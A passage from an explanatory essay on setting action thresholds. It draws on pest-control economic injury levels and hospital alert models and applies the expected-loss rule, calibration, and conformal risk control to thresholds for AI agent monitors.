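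Researchers who lack the data for probability distributions can still vary their assumptions. Woodill, Nakamoto and colleagues (2017), in *To Spray or Not to Spray*, did this for the coffee berry borer, a beetle first found in Hawaii in 2010. They assumed that spraying was 50% effective and that infestation grew by 35% a month, numbers chosen to fit test plots where infestation reached about 6% by the end of the season with constant spraying and 25% with none. They then changed the assumptions to see which ones affected profit. Infestation at the start of the season had the largest effect, ahead of a pesticide subsidy, which suggests that growers should first clear old fruit from the trees.

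### The expected-loss rule for alerts

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any alert system whose scores can be converted to probabilities. Let C be the cost of intervening, L the loss from the harm if nobody intervenes, K the share of that harm that intervening prevents, and p the probability that the case is harmful.

Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Intervening costs C plus the harm that it fails to prevent, which is p × (1 − K) × L on average. Intervening is therefore cheaper when:

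C + p(1 − K)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − K)L from both sides leaves C < pKL, so the rule is to act when:

p > C / (K × L)

This is the break-even formula from pest control, with a probability in place of a pest count and L in place of V × I × D.

If a review costs $30, a harm costs $3,000 and K is 0.6, the threshold is 30 / (0.6 × 3,000), or 1.7%. The table gives the cost of each outcome.

| | Harmful case | Harmless case |
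|---|---|---|
| Intervene | $30 + 0.4 × $3,000 = $1,230 | $30 |
| Do nothing | $3,000 | $0 |

Textbooks usually write the rule in terms of the two kinds of error:

threshold = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

A false alarm costs C, here $30. A miss costs the difference between doing nothing and intervening in a harmful case, which is $3,000 − $1,230, or $1,770. In symbols, this is L − (C + (1 − K)L), which simplifies to KL − C. Putting both costs into the textbook form gives C / (C + KL − C), which is C / (KL) again. The two versions agree as long as the miss cost excludes the harm that intervention would not have prevented. Using the full $3,000 as the miss cost would give a threshold of 1%, which is too low.

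The cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm is 1,770 / 30, or 59. At the threshold, 59 of every 60 alerts are false and the reviews still break even. The system's overall positive predictive value will be higher because it also counts alerts far above the threshold, so it can't show whether the threshold is right. A system in which 20% of alerts are correct may still alert on many cases that aren't worth a review, or miss many that are.

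If a review prevented only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would be 10%. If it prevented 1% or less, no probability would be high enough to justify one, and the right course would be to improve the response before adjusting the alert.

The rule is hard to apply when the possible harm is very large. With an L of $30 million, the threshold is about one in 600,000, and few monitors can reliably estimate probabilities that small. Pedigo, Hutchins and Higley (1986), in *Economic Injury Levels in Theory and Practice*, regard human life as priceless and conclude that an economic limit is virtually impossible for most medical pests. If L were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and a hospital would have to respond to every patient all the time. But staff who answer one alert leave other patients waiting, so C includes harm to those patients as well as wages. The hospital can then compare risks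 to different people without putting a price on anyone's life.

Someone who wants the lowest average cost can set the threshold using the average of K × L, without knowing K or L exactly. If the harm is equally likely to be $1,000 or $5,000, and intervention prevents 60% of it either way, the threshold is still 1.7%. But intervention may work worst when the harm is greatest. If it prevents 90% of the small harm and only 30% of the large one, K still averages 0.6 and L still averages $3,000, but the harm prevented averages $1,200 instead of $1,800, so the threshold rises to 2.5%. Experts can easily miss this if they estimate K and L separately.

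### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule is reliable only when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If they are all twice as high as they should be, a case rated at 1.7% has a real risk of about 0.8%, so a $30 review prevents only $15 of harm on average. If they are half what they should be, a case just below the threshold has a real risk of about 3.3%. Skipping that review saves $30 but fails to prevent $60 of harm on average.

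Someone who knows about such an error can correct for it by moving the threshold to 3.3% for the model that doubles the risks, or to 0.83% for the one that halves them. The threshold should be the score at which 1.7% of cases turn out to be harmful. Errors far from the threshold don't change which cases are reviewed. A case with a true risk of 60% would be reviewed whether the model gave it 60% or 90%.

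Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 cases with a true risk of 1.7%, 17 would be harmful on average, but chance could easily produce anything from 9 to 25. A developer who found 12 harmful cases could not tell whether the model's estimate was too high or the sample happened to contain few harmful cases.

A change in the base rate can do far more damage than random error. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on staged tests in which one case in ten is harmful, then uses it where one in a thousand is. If harmful and harmless cases each score as they did in the tests, a case at the 1.7% threshold has an actual risk of about 0.015%, and each $30 review at the threshold would prevent about 27 cents of harm. The developer's costs and formula are still correct, but the probabilities were calibrated on a different population.

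### Thresholds without loss data

When nobody has measured the harm a pest does, entomologists set a nominal threshold based on their knowledge of the pest and their field experience. The Canola Council, a Canadian industry body, gives the example of 8 to 12 grasshoppers per square metre of canola. Such thresholds usually stay the same when crop prices or treatment costs change, because there is no formula to put the new prices into.

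Weakly supported thresholds are common. According to AHDB's *A review of invertebrate pest thresholds*, 16 of the 22 pests that attack oilseed rape and cereals in the UK have thresholds, but nobody knows where eight of those thresholds came from. Some of the eight may rest on good, forgotten trials, but a farmer has no way to tell. *Without up to date pest thresholds sustainable agriculture is nothing but a pipe-dream* (Leather and Atanasova, 2017) describes similar problems in Bulgaria and North America, and reports that Alberta's official website calls many of its thresholds nominal. The original British threshold for the grain aphid dates from 1979, when cereals were about 50% taller, and Leather and Atanasova can't say whether the right number is now higher or lower.

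Suppliers of monitoring tools also set thresholds where evidence is lacking. *Possibilities for IPM Strategies in European Laying Hen Farms for Improved Control* (Decru, Mul and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the control of the poultry red mite, which feeds on hens' blood, and found no generally valid threshold. Several monitoring methods and treatments come with their own thresholds, but none is scientifically proven. The most promising candidate, to treat once more than 20% of traps contain mites at three checks in a row, came from observations on three farms. For the same reason, a company that buys an AI monitor with a default threshold should ask where the number came from.

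#### Getting better guesses from experts

It is better to ask experts for C, K and L separately, with a range for each, than to ask them for the threshold itself. The threshold can then be calculated from their answers. Few people can judge whether 0.5% or 5% is the right threshold for a monitor on coding agents, but a security engineer may have a fair idea of what a leaked password costs to clean up. The experts should answer alone at first, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. In the Delphi method, they then see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Including a few questions with known answers shows whose ranges are too narrow.

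Asking separate questions also shows where experts disagree. Suppose one expert wants a threshold of 5% and another wants 0.5%. Both think that a review costs $30 and prevents 60% of the harm, but the first puts the harm at $1,000 and the second at $10,000. They can look for records of past incidents instead of arguing about percentages. If they find none and each estimate is equally credible, the average harm is $5,500 and the threshold is 0.9%. Averaging the two thresholds would give 2.75%, which is about three times as high.

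The pests of trees and shrubs in gardens and parks are so varied, and the data so scarce, that *Pest Index* (Weston, 2008) proposed rating the threat each organism poses to the plant and using the rating to help set a threshold. With a rating scale, experts consider the same things for each pest, but they still lack the missing measurements, so a threshold set this way is still nominal.

#### Are nominal thresholds arbitrary?

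Some entomologists think that certain nominal thresholds are worse than none. In the trade magazine PCT in 2015, Greene, who coordinated pest management for US federal buildings, criticized the use of action thresholds indoors. Greene's main example was a pamphlet on pest control in schools that the state of Maryland commissioned in 2000. It set the cockroach threshold at two in a classroom, one in a kitchen and five in a maintenance area, without explaining why. Greene objected that such numbers are arbitrary, that customers ignore them and bring their own bug spray, and that a threshold of one is hardly different from no threshold.

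Greene is right about cockroaches, and the expected-loss rule helps explain why. Baits and traps are cheap and carry little risk, so C is small, while most people find even one cockroach in a kitchen unacceptable. The best threshold is therefore close to zero, and a number like two adds nothing. Likewise, if an automated check on an AI agent used almost no resources and delayed nobody, it should run every time. Greene's objection is weaker where intervening is expensive. A farmer without a threshold still has to decide whether to spray, and will use some private rule that nobody else can examine.

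A threshold based on a guess can be tested once it is written down. The UK threshold for the gout fly, whose larvae bore into wheat stems, is eggs on half the shoots of winter wheat. *Thresholds and prediction models to support the sustainable management of herbivorous insects* (Leybourne, Storer and colleagues, 2024) checked this threshold against the injury-level formula, allowing for wheat's ability to grow new shoots and fill larger grains after an attack. It concluded that the crop can tolerate more damage than the threshold assumes. This assessment is theoretical, and only field trials can show how far the threshold should rise.

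## Testing and revising a threshold in use

A threshold may be wrong from the start, or it may become wrong later because prices, the treatment or the biology change. The reason for a revision determines what people have to measure again. A new price may need only a recalculation, while a bad original estimate may need new field trials. Many thresholds have had neither. AHDB found that many British ones were at least 20 years old and might not suit current crop varieties or farming methods.

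### When prices change

Ragsdale and colleagues calculated their soybean aphid thresholds for soybeans selling at $5.50 to $6.50 a bushel. When prices rose, some people argued that farmers should spray at fewer than 250 aphids per plant, because each lost bushel now cost more. In 2008 Iowa State University Extension published a new injury level of 452 aphids per plant, well below the old average of 674. The new level was for soybeans at $15 a bushel, with a yield of 50 bushels per acre and a treatment cost of $8 an acre.

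The 2007 equations give a much lower figure. Treatment costs 1.07% of a crop worth $750 an acre, so the farmer breaks even at 98.93% of the maximum yield:

(0.9985 − 0.9893) / 0.0688 × 10,000 ≈ 1,330 aphid-days

(1,330 × 0.138 + 1) / 1.138 ≈ 162 aphids per plant

162 / 1.138⁷ ≈ 66 aphids per plant

The injury level is therefore 162, and the threshold with a week's notice is 66. The equations produce 452 only if treatment costs about $20 an acre or soybeans sell for about $5.90 a bushel, close to the old price. SDSU Extension's *Should I Spray for Soybean Aphids* repeated the calculation for six insecticide treatments at 2016 prices, when soybeans sold for about $10. Its results do match the equations, with thresholds from 113 to 243.

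In theory, the case for acting earlier is strong. If aphids multiply at the average rate and spraying takes a week to arrange, a farmer who orders it at 250 aphids lets about 3,760 more aphid-days build up than one who orders it at 66. According to the regression line, the farmer who waits loses another 2.6% of the crop. With soybeans at $15 a bushel, that is about $19 an acre, more than twice the price of the spray.

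Entomologists kept the threshold at 250 aphids per plant anyway. SDSU Extension argues that yield loss is almost impossible to detect below about 485 aphids per plant, so a lower injury level has no practical value. A 2016 joint statement by entomologists at ten universities, reprinted by Iowa State University Extension, recommends treating 250 as a fixed number. They wrote that the biology had not changed since 2007, although prices had.

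The figure of 485 is a weak defence of 250. Ten of the 36 injury levels in Ragsdale and colleagues' published table are below 485, and the lowest is 275. Dismissing injury levels below 485 means dropping those ten as well, which raises the average threshold from 273 to about 320. A farmer who needed a week's notice and wanted to spray before aphids reached 485 would also have to order the treatment at 196, not 250.

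A loss that researchers can't detect may still be worth preventing. In the 2007 trials, researchers could not detect a loss of one bushel per acre, but at $15 a bushel that loss costs nearly twice as much as the spray. If yields in otherwise identical plots vary with a standard deviation of 7%, researchers would need about 770 plots at each of two thresholds to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference in yield, or about 85 at each to detect a 3% difference.

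The entomologists have better arguments, however. The plots used as the undamaged standard in the 2007 trials averaged 1,567 aphid-days, more than the 1,330 at which this farmer supposedly breaks even. Some plots had far fewer, but the trials are still a poor guide to a loss that small. The yield at zero aphids, where the regression line starts, also has a 95% confidence interval from 98.4% to 101.6%. Moving only that starting point across its interval moves the threshold for $15 soybeans from zero to about 190.

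Direct tests also count against very low thresholds. The Iowa plots sprayed at just over 10 aphids did no better than plots sprayed at 250. In 2006, when aphids peaked below 250, Iowa researchers compared sprayed and unsprayed plots and saw no difference in yield. Populations rarely exceeded 250 in their 2004 and 2006 Iowa studies, so a farmer who sprayed at 66 would often have paid for spraying when no outbreak was coming. This is good evidence against a threshold of 66, but it can't show whether 200 or 250 is the better threshold.

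Thresholds for some other pests change with prices. Canola Council of Canada's *Insect thresholds* gives tables for the bertha armyworm, a caterpillar that eats canola pods. The threshold is 11 larvae per square metre when canola sells for $12 a bushel and spraying costs $8 an acre. GRDC's *Want fewer sprays* (2024) advises Australian grain growers to adjust thresholds themselves each season for crop value and control costs. A computer could easily do this every day, but someone still has to check that the new threshold lies within the range where researchers have measured the damage.

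### When the treatment changes

In Arizona, new insecticides changed what cotton growers had to count. Researchers had set the whitefly threshold at five adults per leaf when growers relied on mixtures containing pyrethroids, a common class of insecticide. By 1995 whiteflies had become much less susceptible to these mixtures. The next year growers gained emergency access to buprofezin and pyriproxyfen, which disrupt the development of young whiteflies but have little effect on adults, so counting adults was no longer enough to show when to spray.

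Naranjo and Ellsworth describe how researchers added a provisional threshold of 0.5 to 1 large nymph (a late immature stage) per 3.88-square-centimetre leaf disk. They based it on Israeli experience with the same chemicals and on how whitefly populations usually grew in Arizona. Further field experience suggested spraying when there were three to five adults per leaf and nymphs were present, a sign that the insects were breeding in the field.

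Growers then followed a chart that combined the adult and nymph counts. If neither count exceeded its threshold, they sampled again in three to seven days. If only the nymph count exceeded its threshold, they could sample again in three days or apply buprofezin. Checking 30 leaves for both stages took about seven minutes, compared with five for adults alone. In a commercial-scale test, the nymph counts led to the correct decision nearly 89% of the time.

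An algorithm that could only adjust the number of adults per leaf would have missed this change. People saw that the system was counting the wrong stage because they knew how the new chemicals worked. Naranjo and Ellsworth credit the whole programme with cutting insecticide sprays by 70% and saving growers more than $200 million over 14 years. The programme also included less harmful insecticides and the protection of predators, so the thresholds account for only part of these results.

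Changing the response to an AI alert can move the alert's threshold just as far. In the earlier example, a $30 review that prevented 60% of a $3,000 harm justified a threshold of 1.7%. If the company replaces the review with an automatic block that costs $5 in lost work and prevents 95% of the harm, the threshold falls to about 0.18%. The developer may never have checked whether the model's probabilities are accurate at that level.

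### When the biology changes

The soybean aphid trials took place in fields where predators were eating the aphids, so the threshold might have been too high for fields without predators. *What is the Economic Threshold of Soybean Aphids in Enemy-Free Space* (2011) tested this by growing aphids without predators. The aphids took about seven days to increase from the threshold to the injury level, which is as much warning as the threshold is supposed to give. Over two years, plants sprayed at 250 aphids yielded 99.93% as much as the control plants. The threshold therefore still protected yields without predators, which is another reason to doubt that farmers lose much by waiting until 250.

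Abundant predators may instead let farmers wait longer. Suppose the farmer from the worked example, who breaks even at 5,815 aphid-days, finds 250 aphids per plant after growth at the average rate. About 2,050 aphid-days have built up. If that growth rate continues, the total will reach 5,815 in eight days, which leaves just enough time to arrange spraying. If ladybirds slow the aphids to the lowest growth rate in the trials, it will take 11 days, and the farmer can count again before deciding. If ladybirds reduce the aphids by 10% a day, the total will never reach 5,815 and spraying would waste money.

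Keasar and colleagues (2023) built a model that compares fixed thresholds with ones adjusted for the number of natural enemies. *The Role of Economic Thresholds to Optimize Insecticide Application in Soybean Production* (2026), a review of research mostly from Brazil, also recommends raising thresholds when natural enemies are abundant. The main drawback is that farmers would have to count predators as well as pests and know how many pests each predator eats. A simpler option is to keep the threshold fixed and check again a few days later if the predator count is high.

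A new crop variety can change the biology too. MON 88702 cotton contains a bacterial gene that protects it against the tarnished plant bug. *Evaluation of Current Tarnished Plant Bug Thresholds in Transgenic MON 88702 Cotton* compared spraying at the standard threshold and at double that threshold, in this cotton and in ordinary cotton. Without spraying, the new cotton had about 6 bugs per three metres and ordinary cotton had about 10. Spraying the new cotton at the standard threshold reduced the count to 2.5, but spraying at double the threshold left it at 6.5, no better than not spraying. To decide which threshold is more profitable, a grower would also have to compare yields and spray costs.

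### When the original estimate was wrong

The British gout fly threshold for winter wheat is eggs on half the plants at the two-leaf stage, when each plant has a single shoot. Leybourne and colleagues write that it has no scientific basis. They used a model of shoot growth to estimate how many shoots a crop would have left in spring if every plant with eggs lost one shoot and any side shoots it would have produced. They assumed that a crop needs at least 400 shoots per square metre to yield about 8 tonnes per hectare, or 500 to be safe.

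The table shows their results for the worst case, in which the larva destroys the plant's main shoot.

| Plants per square metre | Shoots without damage | Half of plants infested | Three-quarters infested | All infested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 701 | 477 | 364 | 252 |
| 250 | 878 | 597 | 457 | 316 |
| 350 | 961 | 656 | 503 | 350 |

The old threshold looks about right for a thin crop, which falls slightly short of 500 shoots when half its plants have eggs. A dense crop still has 503 shoots when three-quarters of its plants have eggs. If the larvae attack later and destroy only the second side shoot or a later one, every crop in the model keeps more than 500 shoots, even when every plant is infested. An earlier field study that Leybourne and colleagues cite also found no significant yield loss with up to half the plants infested. If field trials confirm these results, no single threshold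 will suit every field.

Correcting the arithmetic won't by itself make this threshold useful, because the UK has no approved insecticide against gout fly. Farmers can protect the crop mainly by sowing earlier or more thickly, and it is too late to do either once they find eggs on the young plants. A forecast before sowing would help them more than a corrected egg count. Before revising any threshold, it helps to check whether anyone can still act when a case crosses it.

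### Comparing thresholds side by side

Entomologists at Clemson University tested several thresholds side by side for stink bugs and other insects that feed on soybean pods, because South Carolina's thresholds were about 45 years old. *Reevaluating Insect Treatment Thresholds* (Temple, 2026) describes how the team treated plots at half the standard threshold, at the standard threshold, at double the standard, or whenever any of the insects appeared. Treating below the standard threshold did not increase yields, so the team kept the standard threshold. The half-threshold plots can show only whether farmers should act sooner, so researchers need the double-threshold plots to find out whether farmers could safely wait longer.

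Insects don't always turn up in field trials, so one team simulated damage to soybeans by punching holes in leaves with a 3D-printed tool and removing up to 80% of the plants from some plots. The soybeans tolerated more leaf damage than expected, but the team kept the old thresholds of 30% leaf loss before flowering and 15% afterwards. They also found that scouts often overestimate leaf damage. A scout who estimates 30% when the true figure is 20% is in effect using a lower threshold than the official one, so researchers who correct a threshold should also check how people measure the damage.

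In 1994, while Arizona growers still used the older insecticides, researchers compared five whitefly thresholds. Naranjo and Ellsworth report that waiting to spray until there were ten adults per leaf instead of five had a fairly small effect on whitefly numbers but a relatively large benefit for predators. Lower thresholds cost too much to maintain, and higher ones did not prevent economic loss. If the researchers had counted only whiteflies, they would have missed the main advantage of waiting.

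A trial can also mislead if all its thresholds are too high. *Economic injury levels for Asian citrus psyllid control in process oranges* compared spraying at two different thresholds with monthly spraying and no spraying. The psyllid is a small insect that spreads huanglongbing, a serious citrus disease that many trees in the study already had. The table shows yields at one of the two groves, in kilograms of soluble solids (mainly sugar) per hectare.

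| Treatment | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spraying | 1,494 | 1,433 | 1,560 | 1,710 |
| Spray at 0.7 adults per tap of a branch | 1,469 | 1,524 | 1,615 | 1,618 |
| Spray at 0.2 adults per tap | 1,371 | 1,464 | 1,486 | 1,779 |
| Spray every month | 1,516 | 1,817 | 1,727 | 2,015 |

In the second and fourth seasons, monthly spraying produced a significantly larger harvest than spraying at either threshold, and neither threshold did significantly better than no spraying. If the researchers had compared only the two thresholds, they would have found little difference and might have recommended the higher one to save money. Monthly spraying costs more, so it may not have been the most profitable choice despite the larger harvest. But these results show why a trial should also test always treating and never treating, where that is safe.

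When a threshold seems to fail, the cause may be a late response or other conditions rather than the number itself. *Insecticides outweigh rye cover crop in triggering secondary pest outbreaks* compared watermelon plots managed with a threshold for cucumber beetles with plots on the standard spray programme. The threshold plots produced fewer and smaller fruit in 2023, but the two yielded about the same in 2024. Beetles had twice reached almost 11 per plant in 2023, and spraying was late on one of those occasions. Spider mites were also abundant that year, and the beetles may have kept bees away from the flowers. The paper suggests a lower threshold of two beetles per plant, which would leave more room for delays. Spraying on time at the original threshold might have worked as well with fewer treatments.

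### What happens when farmers use thresholds

Over 12 seasons, *The Role of Economic Thresholds to Optimize Insecticide Application in Soybean Production* compares Brazilian soybean farmers who adopted thresholds with those who didn't. The adopters used 54.1% less insecticide on average, and the difference ranged from 43.3% to 70.6%. They also spent 53.7% less on pest control and harvested about 2.9% more.

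These farmers chose to adopt thresholds, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the thresholds caused. The adopters may have managed their land better in other ways or had fewer pests to begin with. Better farming could easily explain the higher yields. The thresholds are more likely to have caused the reduction in insecticide, because a farmer who sprays only when pests exceed a threshold will skip some treatments that a fixed calendar would require. An earlier comparison on five Brazilian farms found a similar but smaller reduction, averaging 39.7%.

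Thresholds were less clearly profitable in Germany. *Use of insect pest thresholds in oilseed rape and cereals* (Thiel, Mergenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared them with normal practice on 24 farms over two years. Insecticide use fell by 42% in oilseed rape and by 50% in cereals, though the difference in cereals was not statistically significant. Yields did not fall significantly in any crop.

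Monitoring took 42 minutes per hectare each season in oilseed rape, 16 in wheat and 19 in barley. At €20 an hour, monitoring oilseed rape would cost the farmer €14 per hectare, whether or not any pests appeared. Thiel and colleagues concluded that farmers recover the cost of monitoring only when labour and crops are cheap and insecticide is expensive. A threshold can therefore be correct but not worth using, at least for the farmer. Other people may still benefit from less spraying, which is an argument for helping farmers pay for monitoring.

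Another solution is to count faster. SDSU Extension recommends a shortcut for soybean aphids in which a farmer inspects 11 plants and notes only whether each has more than 40 aphids. If six or fewer do, the farmer doesn't need to spray. If seven to ten do, the farmer inspects more plants. If all 11 do, the farmer checks again in three or four days and sprays if the aphids are still there. Most of the effort therefore goes into fields that are close to the threshold.

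Some growers spray without regard to the threshold, so changing it would not affect what they do. *Comparing Prophylactic Versus Threshold-Based Insecticide Programs for Striped Cucumber Beetle Management* followed commercial watermelon fields where beetles stayed below the threshold of five per plant all season. Some growers sprayed as many as ten times, though beetles also stayed below the threshold in the few unsprayed fields. The growers may have been spraying against other pests.

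### A procedure for revising a threshold

Whoever sets a threshold should write down at the same time what will trigger a review. Useful triggers include a new treatment or response, a new crop variety or model version, serious harm in a case that stayed below the threshold, and a change in costs that would move the calculated threshold by more than, say, 25%. A fixed review date is also necessary because gradual changes may never set off these triggers. South Carolina's farmers changed their soybean varieties, tillage and weed control over 45 years while the thresholds stayed the same.

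The reviewers should first check whether people followed the existing threshold and acted in time. If they did, the evidence needed to revise it depends on what changed. If a price changed, the reviewers can recalculate the threshold and check that researchers have measured harm at the new level. A new treatment requires new measurements of how much harm it prevents and how long it takes to work. If the pest, the crop or the monitored AI agent has changed, the same count or score may no longer correspond to the same amount of harm. If nobody can find the original evidence, the reviewers should treat the threshold as a guess, however long people have used it.

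A trial should compare the current threshold with half and double that level, assigned at random, and include the extremes where that is safe. The people running it should decide in advance what difference would matter and how many cases they need to detect it. Otherwise, they may conclude that the thresholds work equally well when the trial was just too small. With an AI alert system, a developer can also record the scores without showing them to anyone and count the alerts that each threshold would have produced for the same cases, but this silent test can't measure how much harm the alerts would prevent. Once the alerts are live, reviewers should also check a random sample of cases below the threshold, since interventions distort the outcome data from the cases above it.

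The reviewers should agree on a decision rule before they see the results, including what happens if the trial is inconclusive. They should also keep any safety margin separate from the estimate. The Clemson team measured a drop in yield once young soybean crops had lost 50% to 60% of their plants, and set the threshold at 40% to 50% to leave time for treatment. If farmers can later treat faster, researchers can reduce the margin without repeating the trials. Entomologists can estimate how much damage a crop tolerates, but the people who bear the costs should have a say in the size of the margin. For an AI system, a named person should approve any change to the threshold before it takes effect.

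The published record should include the new threshold, the calculation, the data, the reasons for the decision and the date of the next review, so that other people can find mistakes. Ragsdale and colleagues printed their equations with their 2007 table of soybean aphid thresholds, which lets anyone see that two of the thresholds, for expensive treatment and low yields, are about 8% lower than the equations give. These two are probably misprints, because the published average of 273 fits the higher figures.

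## Letting an algorithm fit the threshold to data

A field trial of a few thresholds takes at least a season, while an algorithm can try every possible threshold on last year's records in seconds. This makes learned thresholds attractive where records are plentiful, as in hospitals. But someone still has to choose the rule the algorithm uses to decide which threshold is best.

### What the fitting rules assume

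The easiest rule to defend is minimum expected cost. People state how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm counts the false alarms in past data, adds the misses multiplied by that ratio, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, this gives about the same answer as the expected-loss rule. Searching the data also finds the right threshold when the scores aren't calibrated, which is an advantage over using the formula alone.

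Many developers avoid stating a cost ratio by choosing the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, the share of harmful cases caught minus the share of harmless cases flagged. This choice still implies a cost ratio, which depends on the base rate.

Suppose a share b of all cases are harmful, and the system alerts on one more case whose probability of harm is p. The share of harmful cases caught rises in proportion to p / b, and the share of harmless cases flagged rises in proportion to (1 − p) / (1 − b). The extra alert improves the index when:

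p / b > (1 − p) / (1 − b)

This simplifies to p > b, so the best threshold for a calibrated model is the base rate. If half of all cases are harmful, Youden's index weights misses and false alarms equally. If one in 1,000 is harmful, it weights a miss 999 times as heavily as a false alarm, whether the harm is a death or a lost file.

The F1 score is another common choice. It combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught:

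F1 = 2 × correct alerts / (all alerts + all harmful cases)

One more alert adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 the model can reach. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%, so the rule always counts a miss as at least as bad as a false alarm. The threshold also rises when the model improves. If a better model raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.8, the threshold would go from 22% to 40%. A miss would then count as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 3.5 times, although missing a dying patient would be as bad as before.

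### Two formulas in intensive care

In *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025) applied both formulas to one model, which estimates once a day the chance that a patient in intensive care will die within 48 hours. They trained the model on half of 9,786 stays at a German university hospital and chose the thresholds on the other half. Youden's index gave a threshold of 2.1%, with alarms on 29.0% of patient-days. F1 gave a threshold of 20.0%, with alarms on 4.5% of patient-days. The table converts their results to 10,000 patient-days.

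| Per 10,000 patient-days | Youden (2.1%) | F1 (20.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Days followed by death within 48 hours | 464 | 464 |
| Correct alarms | 398 | 203 |
| Misses | 66 | 261 |
| False alarms | 2,507 | 246 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 13.7% | 45.2% |
| Implied cost ratio, if risks are calibrated | 47 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

The implied ratio is (1 − threshold) / threshold, so the Youden threshold of 2.1% gives 0.979 / 0.021, or about 47. A hospital that used this threshold would be acting as if one missed death were as bad as 47 false alarms, compared with four false alarms under the F1 threshold.

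The figure of 47 holds only if the model's 2.1% is the true risk. A perfectly calibrated model should have its Youden threshold at the base rate, which is 4.6% here and implies a ratio of about 21. Britsch and colleagues report excellent calibration overall, but the model may understate risks in this range, or Youden's index may be so flat there that its peak fell at 2.1% by chance. The F1 threshold is close to its theoretical value, which is half the model's best F1 of about 0.44.

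If these were the only two options, raising the threshold from 2.1% to 20.0% would avoid about 12 false alarms for each extra miss. If a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, the higher threshold does less total harm, equivalent to 2,856 false alarms against 3,167. If a miss counts as much as 20, the lower threshold does less harm, at 3,827 against 5,466. The right weight for a miss is lower than the seriousness of a death suggests, because some of these patients would have died whatever the staff did.

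Britsch and colleagues rejected using either formula alone because they judged the Youden threshold's alarm rate unacceptably high and the F1 threshold's share of deaths caught too low for clinical practice. They instead used both thresholds to sort patients into low, intermediate and high risk. This design is sensible, but people still decided what was acceptable, and they never said how much worse they considered a missed death than a false alarm. The same thresholds put 23.6% of patient-days at intermediate or high risk at a hospital in Boston, compared with 29.0% in Germany.

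Few developers examine these costs. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of models that predict acute confusion in hospital patients. Only 15 reported calibration, and three reported a decision-curve analysis, which shows how useful a model is at different cost ratios.

An algorithm can recommend an absurd threshold if its model leaves out a cost. In *Robust Pest Management Using Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Hau and colleagues simulated codling moth control in an apple orchard and compared spraying thresholds. Their first model had no cost for spraying, so it recommended spraying all the time. After they added that cost and a penalty for damaged apples, the best average result and the best worst case now came from different thresholds, and an algorithm can't determine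 which of these a grower should prefer.

### Setting a limit on misses

Some people find it easier to say what share of harms they could tolerate missing than to give a cost ratio. Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, turns such a limit into a threshold:

1. People define the harm and choose the highest miss rate they will accept, say 5%.
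2. They collect cases that they know were harmful, say 200, and the model scores each one.
3. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm counts how many of the 200 score below it. These are the misses.
4. The algorithm adds one to that count, divides by 201, and picks the highest threshold at which the result is no more than 5%.

The method adds one to both the misses and the total to account for the next harmful case, which it counts as a miss because its score is still unknown. Nine misses therefore give 10 / 201, or 4.98%, and ten give 11 / 201, or 5.47%, so at most nine of the 200 known harms may fall below the threshold.

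The guarantee assumes that the next harmful case comes from the same source as the 200. If so, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 201 scores. The threshold is the tenth-lowest of the 200 known scores, so the next case has at most a 10 in 201 chance of falling below it. This works for any model, however badly calibrated, but the developer must first finish training the model on separate data, a condition *ReCIRC* (2026) states explicitly.

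Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the model could miss. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 1,000 images to set the threshold and 781 to check it. The average miss rate was 9.87%. Because random splits of one dataset make the new images resemble the old ones, this test confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence of how the method would perform at a new hospital.

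The guarantee holds on average over many sets of 200 cases. For a single set, the true miss rate has a 90% chance of being between about 3% and 8%, and about a 45% chance of exceeding 5%. A developer who needs more certainty has to collect more cases or set a stricter limit.

The method also needs at least 19 known harms to meet a 5% limit on misses, and at least 99 to meet a 1% limit. With fewer, the system has to alert on everything, even if a threshold catches every known harm.

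The procedure also doesn't limit false alarms. The intensive-care model missed 14% of deaths while raising alarms on 29% of patient-days, so limiting missed deaths to 5% would mean many more alarms. People who choose a miss rate without seeing the resulting workload don't know how many false alarms they have agreed to accept to avoid each miss.

Developers of AI agents have begun to use the same approach. *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate phone apps, and the user specifies the tolerated level of harm. This limit covers the rate of harmful actions that the agent carries out, not the share of harmful actions that the system misses. Whoever sets the limit has to know the difference, because if only 1% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, a 2% limit would allow all the harmful ones.

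#### When future cases differ

Fitting a threshold to data works only if future harms resemble past ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024), which applies the method to lung scans, informally describes this requirement as having a representative sample. A company that calibrates a monitor on last year's attacks doesn't have a representative sample of the attacks it will face next year.

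*CRC-Screen* (2026) deals with this problem in screening synthetic DNA orders for the genes of pathogens and toxins. It sets the threshold using known hazards, then tests it on hazards from biological families left out of the calibration data. The guarantee weakens by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event in the old and new populations. If that distance is 10 percentage points, a 5% limit guarantees only that the miss rate stays below 15%. *CRC-Screen* estimates the distance by comparing scores from the two populations and describes this estimate as coarse. Nobody can make that comparison for a truly new kind of hazard, because there are no scores for it yet.

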